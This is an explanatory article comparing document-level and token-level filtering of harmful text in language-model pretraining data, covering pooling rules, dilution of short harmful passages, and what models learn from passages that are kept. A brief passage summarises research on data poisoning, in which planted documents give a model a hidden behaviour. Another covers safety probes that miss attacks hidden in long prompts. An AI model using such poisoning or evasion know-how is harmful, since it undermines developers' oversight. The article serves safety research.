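# Filtering Training Documents That Are Only Partly Harmful: Document-Level and Token-Level Methods Compared

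## How training data are filtered, and why the document is the usual unit

Training data filtering means removing unwanted text from the corpus, the collection of text used to train a language model. Developers do it partly for quality, since much of the web is spam, boilerplate or repetition, and partly for safety, since some of it is hate speech, private addresses or knowledge useful for building weapons. The argument for filtering before training is that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has acquired it, because users can bring it back with crafted prompts or a little further training (Rathi and Radford, 2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*).

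Most harm filters give each web page or file a single score and keep or drop all of it, which is called document-level filtering. This suits pages that are harmful throughout, but many pages are mixed-content documents, which contain benign text and at least one harmful passage, whether the author asserts the passage or quotes it. For example, a long forum thread may include one abusive post, or a newspaper may quote a racist remark to condemn it. With such a page, a developer must either train on the harmful passage or lose the benign text around it. The alternative is to filter at a finer granularity, by keeping or dropping smaller units such as paragraphs, sentences or even fragments of words.

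### Tokens, documents and the training loss

Developers build a language model in stages. The first, pretraining, uses by far the most text and trains the model to predict what comes next in the corpus. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Beam, an open-weight model developed by Reflection, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that its pretraining covered 23.8 trillion tokens, counting repeats. A harmful span is a run of consecutive tokens that a labeller or classifier marks as harmful.

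A document is one item in the corpus, such as a web page, a book or a file of code. Developers have some choice over where one document ends and the next begins. When building *Dolma*, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) had to decide whether to treat a Reddit thread as one document or each comment as its own. They tested both options on small models and chose separate comments, which gave better results. The choice also affects filtering, because an abusive comment is a wholly harmful document if comments are separated, but a passage in a mixed-content document if the thread is kept whole.

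During pretraining the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure penalises it according to how little probability it gave to the token that actually follows. For a document of n tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and a model with parameters θ, the next-token loss is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ), with the sum running over t = 1, …, n.

A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum (using natural logarithms), and one to which it gave probability 0.01 adds 4.61. Training adjusts θ to make the total smaller. Each token contributes one term, so a harmful span of 100 tokens contributes 100 terms whether it stands alone or sits in the middle of a long, otherwise harmless page. The surrounding text changes how predictable those tokens are but does not remove them from the sum. Training therefore uses every token in a page, although developers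 have usually selected the material by whole pages.

### From crawl to corpus

Training data come mostly from crawls, which are bulk downloads of web pages. Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes crawls, put 2.16 billion pages into its October 2026 archive. It also distributes files that contain only the body text of each page, without code or images (Common Crawl, *Web Archiving File Formats Explained*, 2024).

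Filtering starts with simple rules that take little computation and remove the most documents. The developers of the open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025) began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. They removed pages whose addresses contained banned words (about 1% of the pool), then pages that were very short, very long or repetitive, or that contained relatively few letters and digits, and finally pages that a language classifier did not recognise as English. That left 38.7 billion documents, about 15% of the pool. The developers of a German-first model for mobile phones, described in *From Data to Device* (2026), first ran the steps that discard the most text for the least computation, so that later steps did not process pages that would be removed anyway.

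Most of this filtering is for quality. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest published description of a pipeline aimed at harm. The researchers wanted a model to lack knowledge that could help someone work toward biological weapons. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the dangerous topics, then ran a simple text search for those terms in every document of the corpus. Documents with fewer than two matches stayed in without further review. This step took very little compute and cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents.

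The rest could go to a classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a text belongs to the unwanted category. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184 example documents, some labeled by experts and others by a language model. They removed every document that scored above a fixed threshold and kept the others, in each case treating the document as a whole. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the full filtering run took a day and a half on 80 high-end processors.

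The classifier is used because terms on the word list, such as "pathogen", also appear in a great deal of ordinary biology. In the data for the last phase of training, the word list alone would have removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%, so nearly half of the documents flagged by the word list were kept.

Developers set the threshold in different ways. To train a multilingual model, *Apertus* (2025) scored whole documents for toxicity and dropped the highest-scoring 5% in each language. This quota is easy to apply, but it removes the same share from every language, however toxic that language's web pages are. A fixed cut-off is more common, and the result can depend heavily on where it is set. Soldaini and colleagues scored single sentences for hate and sexual content and compared two very different cut-offs. A cut-off of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3%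 of the text, and a cut-off of 0.0004 removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. Small test models generally did better when trained on the more heavily filtered text, but the team chose the 0.4 cut-off because the stricter one would have left too few tokens.

### Which filters developers use, and how much they disclose

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the filtering methods they found into eight kinds.

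| Kind of filter | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Train only on trusted collections such as Wikipedia and books | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Document seeding | Pick pages by a heuristic, such as links with at least three upvotes on Reddit | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
| Quality-based | Drop documents too unlike a high-quality reference set | GPT-3, Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Drop text that a trained classifier scores as toxic | Qwen, Gemma, OLMo |
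| Rule-based | Flag text that contains words from a list | T5, Falcon |
| URL blacklist | Drop everything from listed websites | Falcon |
| Human in the loop | People choose the sites to crawl or label examples | LaMDA, BLOOM |
| Safety policy | Remove or merely flag text under the developer's own policy | Gemini, Llama 3 |

The first three kinds are not really harm filters, although developers have sometimes leaned on them as if they were. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested this on samples from Common Crawl. A quality filter that used the Reddit-linked pages as its reference set removed 45% of sentences, yet 69.3% of the sentences that word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged were still there afterwards. Well-written text can be hateful, and badly written text is usually harmless. (The word lists and toxicity classifiers have a side effect of their own, in that they remove mentions of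 women more often than mentions of men.)

The survey found no mention of harm filtering for ten further models or model families, including Claude, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. This is weak evidence about practice, since developers may filter without reporting it, and Rathi and Radford write that most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering for safety. Where reports do mention filtering, they often give too little detail to reproduce it. The Gemma report, which Stranisci and Hardmeier quote, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content" and adds little more. Stranisci and Hardmeier see a decline in openness since an earlier generation of models whose developers published both their filters and the results.

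The newest models in the survey date from 2024, but the habit has persisted. Reflection's report on Beam devotes many pages to quality filtering, with token counts for every stage. Deduplication, rules and classifiers cut English web text, for instance, from 100.8 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion. Safety filtering of the same corpus gets one paragraph, with no thresholds and no figure for how much text was removed. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell what unit of text a commercial model's harm filter works on, and the detailed evidence has to come from researchers who train their own, smaller models.

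### Why the document became the unit

The simplest reason filters usually work on whole documents is that text is collected as documents. A crawler fetches pages, each with one address, and the early steps of a pipeline (checking addresses against lists, identifying languages, removing duplicates) mostly record their results for each page, so a harm score can be added to the same record.

Documents are also easier to label than tokens. A classifier needs labelled examples to learn from, and a person or a language model can judge a whole page at once. A page can also take its label from its source, as when every paper in a virology collection is labelled virology. Rathi and Radford call labelled documents "relatively plentiful" and note that single tokens have no obvious source of labels.

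Document-level filtering also takes less work than token-level filtering, mainly because it needs less labelling and bookkeeping. One decision per page takes little space to store and is easy to act on. The savings in computation are smaller than they look. A word list that clears nine pages in ten saves a lot, but a neural classifier has to process every token of a page to give it even one score, so document-level filtering already requires much of the computation.

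Dropping a whole page also avoids leaving gaps in the text. A page with a missing paragraph may no longer make sense, which can disrupt other steps of the pipeline. For this reason, Soldaini and colleagues removed duplicate paragraphs last.

### Pipelines that already act on parts of documents

The document is the usual unit, but not the only one. Personal data are the standard exception, because a simple pattern can find a telephone number and identify where it starts and ends. In describing its safety filtering, Reflection reports using automated filters to "detect, remove, or redact content", and redaction leaves the rest of the document in place. For Dolma, if a web document held five or fewer email addresses, telephone numbers or network addresses, Soldaini and colleagues replaced each with a special token, and if it held more, they dropped the document. Replacement affected 0.02% of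 documents and removal affected 0.001%.

They treated toxicity similarly, cutting out single sentences that scored above the threshold. Filtering below the document level therefore dates back to at least 2024, for both toxic language and private data. The German-first model's developers still keep or drop whole documents for profanity, but they decide by the ratio of profane terms so that a page with one or two isolated swear words is kept. Rathi and Radford go furthest by filtering single tokens. They either compute no loss on the harmful tokens or hide them from the model altogether.

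### Two documents and two kinds of error

Two invented documents illustrate the trade-off. Document A has 2,000 tokens, with one harmful passage of 100 tokens and 1,900 tokens of ordinary text. Document B is a 600-token article that quotes a hateful statement of 60 tokens and uses the other 540 to criticize it.

A filter can go wrong on them in two ways: it can keep harmful tokens, or it can discard benign ones. Two measures, both counted in tokens, track these errors. Recall is the share of all harmful tokens that the filter removed, and it falls when harmful tokens stay in. Precision is the share of all removed tokens that were harmful, and it falls when benign tokens go out. If the quotation in Document B counts as harmful, the two documents contain 160 harmful tokens out of 2,600, and the possible outcomes are these:

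| Action | Tokens removed | Precision | Recall | Harmful tokens kept | Benign tokens lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both | 0 | undefined | 0% | 160 | 0 |
| Drop only A | 2,000 | 5% | 62.5% | 60 | 1,900 |
| Drop only B | 600 | 10% | 37.5% | 100 | 540 |
| Drop both | 2,600 | 6.2% | 100% | 0 | 2,440 |
| Remove only the two harmful spans | 160 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Document-level filtering can produce only the results in the first four rows. Improving the classifier or changing the threshold only moves the result among those rows, and precision on this pair never rises above 10%. Rathi and Radford argue more generally that a document filter has to remove many benign tokens to catch short harmful sequences, which lowers its precision at a given recall. The figures are better over a whole corpus than in the table, because removing pages that are harmful throughout removes no benign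 tokens. The size of the improvement depends on how much of the harmful content is in mixed-content documents.

Precision and recall counted in documents can hide how much harmless text a document classifier removes. If only two documents contain harmful text and the classifier removes exactly those two, it scores perfectly on both measures, even if most of the tokens it discards are harmless.

The last row shows an ideal result, because a real span filter will miss some harmful tokens and cut some benign ones. It also depends on counting the 60 quoted tokens in Document B as harmful. A labeller who accepts the quotation because the article condemns it would count only 100 harmful tokens in the two documents, all in Document A, and would consider all 600 tokens lost with Document B to be wrongly removed.

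## How a document score dilutes a harmful passage

Whether a filter keeps Document A, which has one harmful passage of 100 tokens among 2,000, depends on how the filter computes the document's score. Most filters start with evidence about small pieces of text, such as a harm probability for each token or sentence, or a list of suspicious words, and use a pooling rule to combine this evidence into one number. Some pooling rules dilute a short harmful passage in the benign text around it, while others avoid this but raise more false alarms on long documents.

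### Four pooling rules

Suppose a classifier gives each token t in a document of n tokens a harm score sₜ between 0 and 1. The simplest rule takes the mean:

mean = (1/n) Σₜ sₜ, with the sum running over t = 1, …, n.

A second rule slides a window of w tokens along the document, averages the scores inside it at each position, and keeps the highest average:

window maximum = maxⱼ (1/w) Σₜ sₜ, with the sum running over the w tokens that start at position j.

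The other two rules need only a list of flagged terms. If listed terms occur k times in the document, then

density = k/n and count = k.

To compare the rules, suppose every token inside a harmful passage scores 0.9 and every other token scores 0.02. The scores in Document A add up to 100 × 0.9 + 1,900 × 0.02 = 128, so its mean is 128/2,000 = 0.064. A 100-token window that lines up with the passage scores 0.9. A 500-token chunk that holds the whole passage scores (90 + 8)/500, or about 0.20. The table also includes Document B, the 600-token article with a 60-token hateful quotation, and a 200-token page containing the same passage as Document A. For the two term rules, suppose the passage contains four listed terms, the quotation contains two, and the rest of the text contains none.

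| Rule | Document A (2,000 tokens) | Same passage in 200 tokens | Document B (600 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.064 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Best 100-token window | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Best 500-token chunk | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Density of listed terms | 0.2% | 2% | 0.33% |
| Count of listed terms | 4 | 4 | 2 |

With these token scores, the mean is 0.02 + 0.88f, where f is the share of tokens that are harmful, so nothing else about the passage affects the mean. A page on which every token scores 0.064 has the same mean as Document A, even though it may contain nothing harmful.

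### One threshold, documents of different lengths

With a threshold of 0.1, the mean rule drops the 200-token page and keeps Document A, although both contain the same harmful passage. It drops documents containing this passage if they are shorter than 1,100 tokens and keeps longer ones. It also drops Document B, which criticizes the statement it quotes, because the quotation takes up a tenth of a fairly short article.

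A rule based on the highest-scoring 100-token window drops all three. Adding benign text to a document can't lower its highest window score, so a harmful passage counts as much in a book as in a short post.

Scoring a document by its highest-scoring window makes false alarms more likely in longer documents. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one harmless window in a thousand, and that these errors are independent. With separate 100-token windows, a harmless 2,000-token page has 20 windows and a 2% chance of at least one false alarm, while a harmless 100,000-token book has 1,000 windows and a 63% chance. A developer can raise the threshold to keep more harmless books, but the filter will then miss more harmful passages.

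A window longer than the passage also dilutes its score, which is why Document B's quotation scores only 0.55 in a 100-token window. Cutting a document into fixed chunks takes less compute than sliding a window along it, but it can split a passage and dilute the score further. If a boundary between two 500-token chunks falls in the middle of Document A's passage, each chunk scores about 0.11 instead of 0.20.

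The term rules differ in much the same way. Adding benign text lowers the density of listed terms, just as it lowers the mean, but never lowers their count. However, the count tends to rise with length even in harmless documents. If a listed term turns up by chance once in every 5,000 tokens of ordinary text, about 6% of harmless 2,000-token pages will contain two or more, compared with about 91% of harmless 20,000-token documents.

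### Filters that average

Some published filters use the mean directly. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, wanted to remove toxic documents with a classifier whose training data consisted mostly of short comments. They therefore split each document into sentences, scored the sentences one by one and averaged the results:

document score = (1/m) Σᵢ R(xⁱ), with the sum running over the m sentences.

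R(xⁱ) is the negative of the probability that sentence i is toxic. The filter discarded documents whose average R(xⁱ) fell below a chosen percentile of the training data. A long article with one vicious sentence could therefore be kept while a short, mildly rude comment was discarded. The individual sentence scores could have located the vicious sentence, but averaging them lost that information.

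Averaging can also happen before any scoring. *DETER* (2026) describes a classifier that picks out medical documents. Many of them were too long for the embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers therefore embedded each document in chunks, rescaled the chunk embeddings to equal length and averaged them, so that every token would contribute. They then applied logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the averaged embedding, the raw score, and converts it into a probability. The weighted sum of an average equals the average of the weighted sums, so the document's raw score is the average of its chunks' raw scores. If one chunk of four would get a probability of 0.95 on its own and the other three 0.018 each, the document gets about 0.09.

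Anthropic's experiments with filtering out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons included several averaging methods. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of named entities that call for extra caution and scored each document by the density of those entities. This method required the least compute of those they tried, but it dilutes harmful passages, since doubling the length of a page with harmless text halves its score.

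Two of their other methods also average over the document, though less obviously. One was FastText, a simple classifier that represents a text by the average of learned vectors for its words and word pairs. The other compared two language models, one of them specialised on harmful weapons text, and flagged a document if the specialised model had much lower perplexity on it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so this method also dilutes the evidence from a short passage. If the specialised model's loss is lower by 1 per token inside Document A's passage and the same as the other model's elsewhere, the average difference is only 0.05.

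For the final filter, Chen and colleagues used a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples rather than any of these, and they report results for a threshold of 0.939. Adding the entity list as a parallel flag brought no consistent benefit. The fine-tuned model scores the text as a whole, and its design does not force it to average across the text.

### Filters that use counts and maxima

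O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter checks each document against a list of 6,178 terms and sends it to a classifier if it contains two or more of them. To keep common biological vocabulary off the list, the researchers required that at least 40% of a term's occurrences in their labelled papers come from papers on the dangerous topics. A stricter version of the filter skips the classifier and drops every document that contains two or more of the terms.

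Document A's passage contains four listed terms, so it would reach the classifier regardless of the page's length. A passage with only one listed term, or a paraphrase with none, would reach it only if the rest of the page contained enough listed terms. If the page never reaches the classifier, the classifier's sensitivity makes no difference.

The next step takes the maximum score across a document's chunks. The classifier, ModernBERT, can process 8,192 tokens at once, so O'Brien and colleagues split longer documents into chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. This protects against dilution in a book, but it does nothing for most web pages. The 500 billion tokens of their main pretraining corpus came from about 410 million documents, an average of roughly 1,200 tokens each. Most documents of that size, including Document A, fit in a single chunk, so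 the maximum is just the classifier's score for the whole page.

They also set a very low threshold, 0.0105, because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. A low threshold partly makes up for dilution, since even Document A's mean score of 0.064 would exceed it, but it also removes many doubtful cases. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed 2.02% of the data for the last phase of training instead of 4.96%, so about three in five of the documents dropped at the lower threshold had no chunk that scored above 0.5.

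Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, went further with maxima in building the training data for SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They rated documents from 0 (safe for everyone) to 5 (highly unsafe). A document can get a 3 for a brief mention of weapons, self-harm or crime, and a 5 for hate speech or instructions for illegal acts. The scoring prompt says to "assign the highest applicable score (do not sum points)". A rater who follows it gives Document A the same score as the 200-token page, because the rating depends on the worst thing in the text and not on its share of the text. (Document B could get a 5 for its quotation, since the scale makes no exception for quoted speech.)

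Two models applied the scale to the corpus. One was a fine-tuned embedding model. Maini and colleagues cut long documents into chunks short enough for it to process and used the highest chunk score. The other was Qwen 2.5-7B, a general language model given the scoring prompt. The final score was the higher of the two models' scores, which was meant to catch as much unsafe text as possible but led to more overrating of harmless documents. Maini and colleagues give no chunking rule for Qwen, and Chen and colleagues give none for Anthropic's fine-tuned classifier. Chen and colleagues refer readers to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) for details of the method. The classifier described there was trained partly using the running maximum of its token scores, but it screens conversations, and the data filter may have worked differently.

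Truncation takes the least compute of the ways to deal with long documents. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) took an excerpt from the start of each document and appended a short sentence typical of racist or nationalist rhetoric. If a language model assigned that sentence a high probability as a continuation, the document was a candidate for removal. They repeated this with several such sentences and used the highest result as the document's score. Memory limits restricted the excerpt and the added sentence to a combined 384 tokens, so the method assumed that the start of a page was representative of the rest. If Document A's harmful passage came after the excerpt, it would not affect the score, even though the score was the highest of several results.

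### Whether learned classifiers dilute

With a fine-tuned classifier such as ModernBERT, dilution depends on what the classifier has learned. These models use attention, which also computes an average, but with learned weights that differ from token to token. In its simplest form,

score = Σₜ aₜvₜ, where aₜ = exp(qₜ) / Σᵤ exp(qᵤ).

Here vₜ is the evidence from token t and qₜ is a learned measure of how much that token should count. If q is the same everywhere, the score is the ordinary mean. If q is 3 higher inside Document A's passage than outside it, each harmful token gets about 20 times the weight of a benign one, and the score rises from 0.064 to 0.47. But if the same passage is in a 20,000-token document, the score falls to 0.10. Attention with these weights therefore reduces dilution but doesn't prevent it. A real classifier stacks many such steps and can do better, but only if it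 has been trained to.

The clearest evidence comes from filters for users' prompts rather than training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tested ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the detectors were probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. The researchers trained them on short prompts, then hid harmful requests in large amounts of code. The comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

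| Detector | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of token scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest attention-weighted mean over 10-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
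| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean and ordinary attention failed almost completely on long prompts. Maximum rules found nearly all the attacks, but a larger version of the maximum probe raised false alarms on 82.1% of long harmless prompts. Attention worked well once its training included long prompts, although this required 22 times the training resources. A full language model that processed the whole prompt missed no more attacks in long prompts than in short ones. Learned classifiers therefore don't necessarily dilute a harmful passage, but those trained only on short texts may dilute it severely. These prompts are hundreds of times longer than a typical web page, so we can infer little about Document A from the size of the failure.

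Maximum pooling also ranked shorter texts better than mean pooling in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which studies how to detect false statements in model answers. On one model, the gap grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points of AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy, when the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens.

The closest test for harmful language is in Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences from social media and Wikipedia comments into numbered lists, and asked three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to pick out the harmful ones. When they held the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences and wrongly flagged more harmless ones. The models generally did best when the harmful sentences came at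 the beginning and worst when they were at the end. They also found open insults more easily than implied ones.

The models' task is harder than a document filter's, because a filter only has to detect that something harmful is present, not locate it. The models estimated the share of harmful sentences fairly well even when they picked the wrong sentences. The lists also lacked the coherence of a real page, and the models had no special training for the task. The result supports the idea that learned models lose sensitivity as harm becomes sparser, but it doesn't show how much sensitivity a fine-tuned pretraining filter would lose.

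Rathi and Radford provide some indirect evidence about such a filter from an experiment in removing medical text. In their corpus, 37% of documents were more than a tenth medical by token count, but their document classifier flagged only 18% of documents. At least 19% of all documents therefore passed the filter despite being more than a tenth medical, and a tenth is twice the harmful share of Document A. About half the tokens in the flagged documents were medical. This fits a classifier that responds more to a page's main topic than to its worst passage, although a different threshold would have changed both figures.

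No published study appears to have measured this dilution directly. To do so, researchers would need to place the same harmful passage at different positions in benign documents of increasing length, then record the score that a trained pretraining filter gives each document. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on answers that a language model had written to harmful or harmless questions, so each test document was meant to be entirely harmful or entirely harmless. A classifier can do well on such a test and still miss a harmful paragraph in the middle of a long page.

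## What a model learns from harmful passages in documents that are kept

If a filter keeps Document A, the benign text that lowers the page's mean harm score mostly does not weaken what the model learns from the harmful passage, because the training loss adds up over tokens instead of averaging over the page. How much the model learns from the passage depends mainly on how often similar passages appear across the corpus.

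### The gradient is a sum over tokens

Training adjusts the parameters θ in small steps, and the gradient of the loss determines the direction of each step. A document's loss has one term per token, so its gradient does too:

∇L(θ) = Σₜ gₜ, where gₜ = −∇ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ).

Cutting the benign text from Document A would leave the harmful passage's 100 terms roughly the same.

In practice, each step uses a batch of many documents, and developers usually divide the total by the number of tokens in the batch. In a batch of a million tokens, Document A's passage accounts for 0.01% of the terms. That share would be the same if the passage were its own page and text from other pages replaced the rest of Document A. The benign text in Document A therefore dilutes the passage no more than benign text from any other page would.

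This changes if developers average the loss within each document before combining documents. Each token then has a weight of 1/2,000 in Document A and 1/100 in a page that contains only the passage, so the passage counts one-twentieth as much in Document A. Pretraining pipelines commonly avoid this by joining documents end to end and cutting the result into sequences of equal length. Averaging the loss within these sequences gives every token the same weight, however long its document was. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built training sequences this way, from randomly joined documents, for *Hubble*, a set of models for studying memorisation.

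The surrounding text can also change the terms themselves. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's raw score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Training therefore pushes the score up with a strength of 0.99 when p is 0.01, but only 0.05 when p is 0.95. If an abusive post appears twice in one forum thread, the model can predict the second copy largely by copying the first, and learns much less from it. An abrupt change of subject makes the start of a passage harder to predict, so the model learns more from it. After a few dozen tokens, a passage supplies most of its own context, so the total effect of the passage in Document A is probably close to what it would be if the passage appeared alone.

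The model also learns to associate a passage with its context. Training raises the probability of the passage given the text before it, so abuse in football threads makes abuse more likely after talk of football in particular. A quotation that follows words of condemnation may teach the model something different.

### French fragments in English pages

GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, is an early example of learning from fragments. Its developers collected about 8 million web pages, or 40 GB of text, and removed the pages that weren't in English. Some of the remaining pages contained scraps of French, such as "Je ne suis pas un imbecile", sometimes with a translation beside them. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) reports that a language detector found only 10 MB of French in the corpus, or 0.025% of the text. Researchers commonly used about 500 times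 as much French to build translation systems without paired examples.

They then gave GPT-2 some example translations followed by a new sentence to translate. It scored 11.5 from French to English on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. This beat several systems designed to learn translation without paired examples, though the best such system scored 33.5. GPT-2 scored only 5 from English to French, slightly worse than substituting words one by one from an automatically built dictionary. Its strong English helped it make some sense of French, but it could hardly write the language.

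Removing non-English pages is a form of document-level filtering, and it left enough French for the model to learn part of a capability. A handful of passages might not have been enough. Ten megabytes is well over a million words, so the model saw common French words many times. French also shares much of its vocabulary with English, and a phrase with its translation beside it is unusually instructive. Radford and colleagues don't say how much of the French was in fragments and how much was in French pages the filter missed.

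### Influence within a document

Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated which parts of a document matter for a particular answer. An influence function approximates how much the log-probability of an answer would change if the training data contained one more copy of a given text. Because the training gradient is a sum over tokens, the estimate splits up in the same way:

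influence ≈ − Σₜ qᵀH⁻¹gₜ.

Here q is the gradient of the answer's log-probability, and H describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. A token contributes a lot if the update from training the model to predict it also makes the answer more likely.

One of their tests asked a 52-billion-parameter model to complete a sentence about the first president of the United States. An influential training text discussed Thanksgiving proclamations, and its influence was often high where the model had to predict "George". Rathi and Radford note that influence can vary substantially within a single document, and they take this, along with GPT-2's ability in French, as a sign that models can learn capabilities from short runs of tokens.

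The estimates can't show exactly what a model would have learned from a passage alone, because each token's term also reflects the rest of the sequence. If a network gathers information at punctuation marks, for instance, a comma may appear influential when the useful content is elsewhere. Grosse and colleagues found the estimates useful for locating the part of a text that mattered, but learned little from whether a single token's influence was positive or negative.

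The estimates also suggest that one text seldom changes much. An influence of 0.1 raises the probability of an answer by about 11%, and higher values were rare. For a model with 22 billion parameters, the most influential 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the question. A single stray passage is therefore unlikely to teach a model much, but many passages with similar effects could.

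### Whether the number or the share matters

A larger corpus may be no better than a longer document at diluting the effect of harmful passages. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this with data poisoning, in which someone plants documents in the training data to give a model a hidden, unwanted behaviour. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and gave larger models proportionally more text. About the same number of planted documents produced the behaviour at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In fine-tuning too, the number of bad documents mattered more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text weakened the behaviour somewhat.

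Wei and colleagues found that a text's share of the training data does affect how well a model memorises it. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into a corpus up to 256 times each. With the same number of copies, an 8-billion-parameter model memorised the material less well when it trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. When the insertions came only in the first quarter of training, a 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten them by the end.

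Two differences probably explain much of the disagreement. Souly and colleagues planted documents that all taught the same simple pattern, which was otherwise absent from the corpus, while Wei and colleagues' insertions each had different content for the model to memorise. Souly and colleagues also mostly enlarged the model along with the corpus. Larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may have offset the extra clean text. Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, for instance, memorised material after fewer repetitions than their 1-billion-parameter model.

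Developers also tend to enlarge models and corpora together, so they can't rely on a growing corpus to make missed passages harmless. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that a filter misses. They did not see this in their own models, which had up to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest, learning medicine took about 30 times as much compute after document filtering and over 7,000 times as much after token removal. This gap is consistent with the idea that models learn a good deal from the harmful passages left in kept documents.

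### How many exposures a fact needs

Stray passages arguably teach a model little precise technical knowledge. To give usable instructions, a model must get names, quantities and the order of steps right, and it may need many consistent exposures to do so. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) trained models with 360 million parameters on text containing invented facts. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures to a fact and levelled off at around 1,000. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that in natural text, too, the frequency of a fact strongly predicts whether a model can recall it. Models also forget between exposures. According to *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), this forgetting follows a power law, so a fact that recurs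 too rarely may fade before it appears again.

A model may learn almost nothing from material that makes up too small a share of its training data, even after many exposures. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into web text and trained models with 70 million parameters. When biographies made up 25% of the mixture or less, the models recalled almost none of the details after a standard training run. At 20%, they still recalled almost none after a much longer run in which each biography appeared about 3,000 times. Recall began to improve steadily only above 30%.

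Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A model lowers its total loss most by storing the facts that appear most often, so it doesn't store rare facts until it is larger or the facts are more common. The percentages are less relevant to harmful text than they look, because even at the 20% level each person's biography made up less than a millionth of the training text. When the researchers dropped some of the biographies so that the rest appeared more often, the models memorised more biographies. The frequency threshold also falls as models grow, so a fact too rare for a small model to learn may be common enough for a large one.

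Other findings make it risky to assume that a model needs a minimum number of exposures to learn something. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models learn some facts that appear only one to ten times in the corpus, although it counts a fact as learned if the model answers a single question about it correctly. Exposures can also accumulate across documents that word the same information differently. When Wei and colleagues inserted paraphrases of biographies instead of exact copies, their larger model became better at supplying personal details from a name alone, at least for frequently repeated biographies.

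Suppose a dangerous fact appears 1,000 times in a corpus, 800 times in documents that a filter drops and 200 times in mixed-content documents that it keeps. In the experiments with invented facts, accuracy was still rising quickly at 200 exposures, so a similar model would probably partly learn the fact. If only five mentions remained, it would probably learn very little.

The argument about exposures applies much better to some kinds of harm than to others. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish precise knowledge, which they think comes from a small subset of documents, from propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't require it. They hypothesize that this is why filtering seems to suppress dangerous scientific knowledge more durably than toxic behaviour. If they are right, stray passages matter least for procedures whose details must be correct,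 such as weapons protocols, and more for insults or contempt toward a group, because thousands of differently worded passages can reinforce the same pattern.

Personal data fall somewhere in between. After training on 16 copies of a biography, Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model could almost always supply a missing detail if the prompt included most of the others, but it did much worse when given only the name.

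### Measuring and limiting leakage

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to limit what a model learns from unwanted text that its labels miss. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of the network for the forget domain, which is the knowledge that developers want to keep out. The retain domain is the knowledge they want to preserve. The method treats text differently depending on its label:

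| Text | What happens in training |
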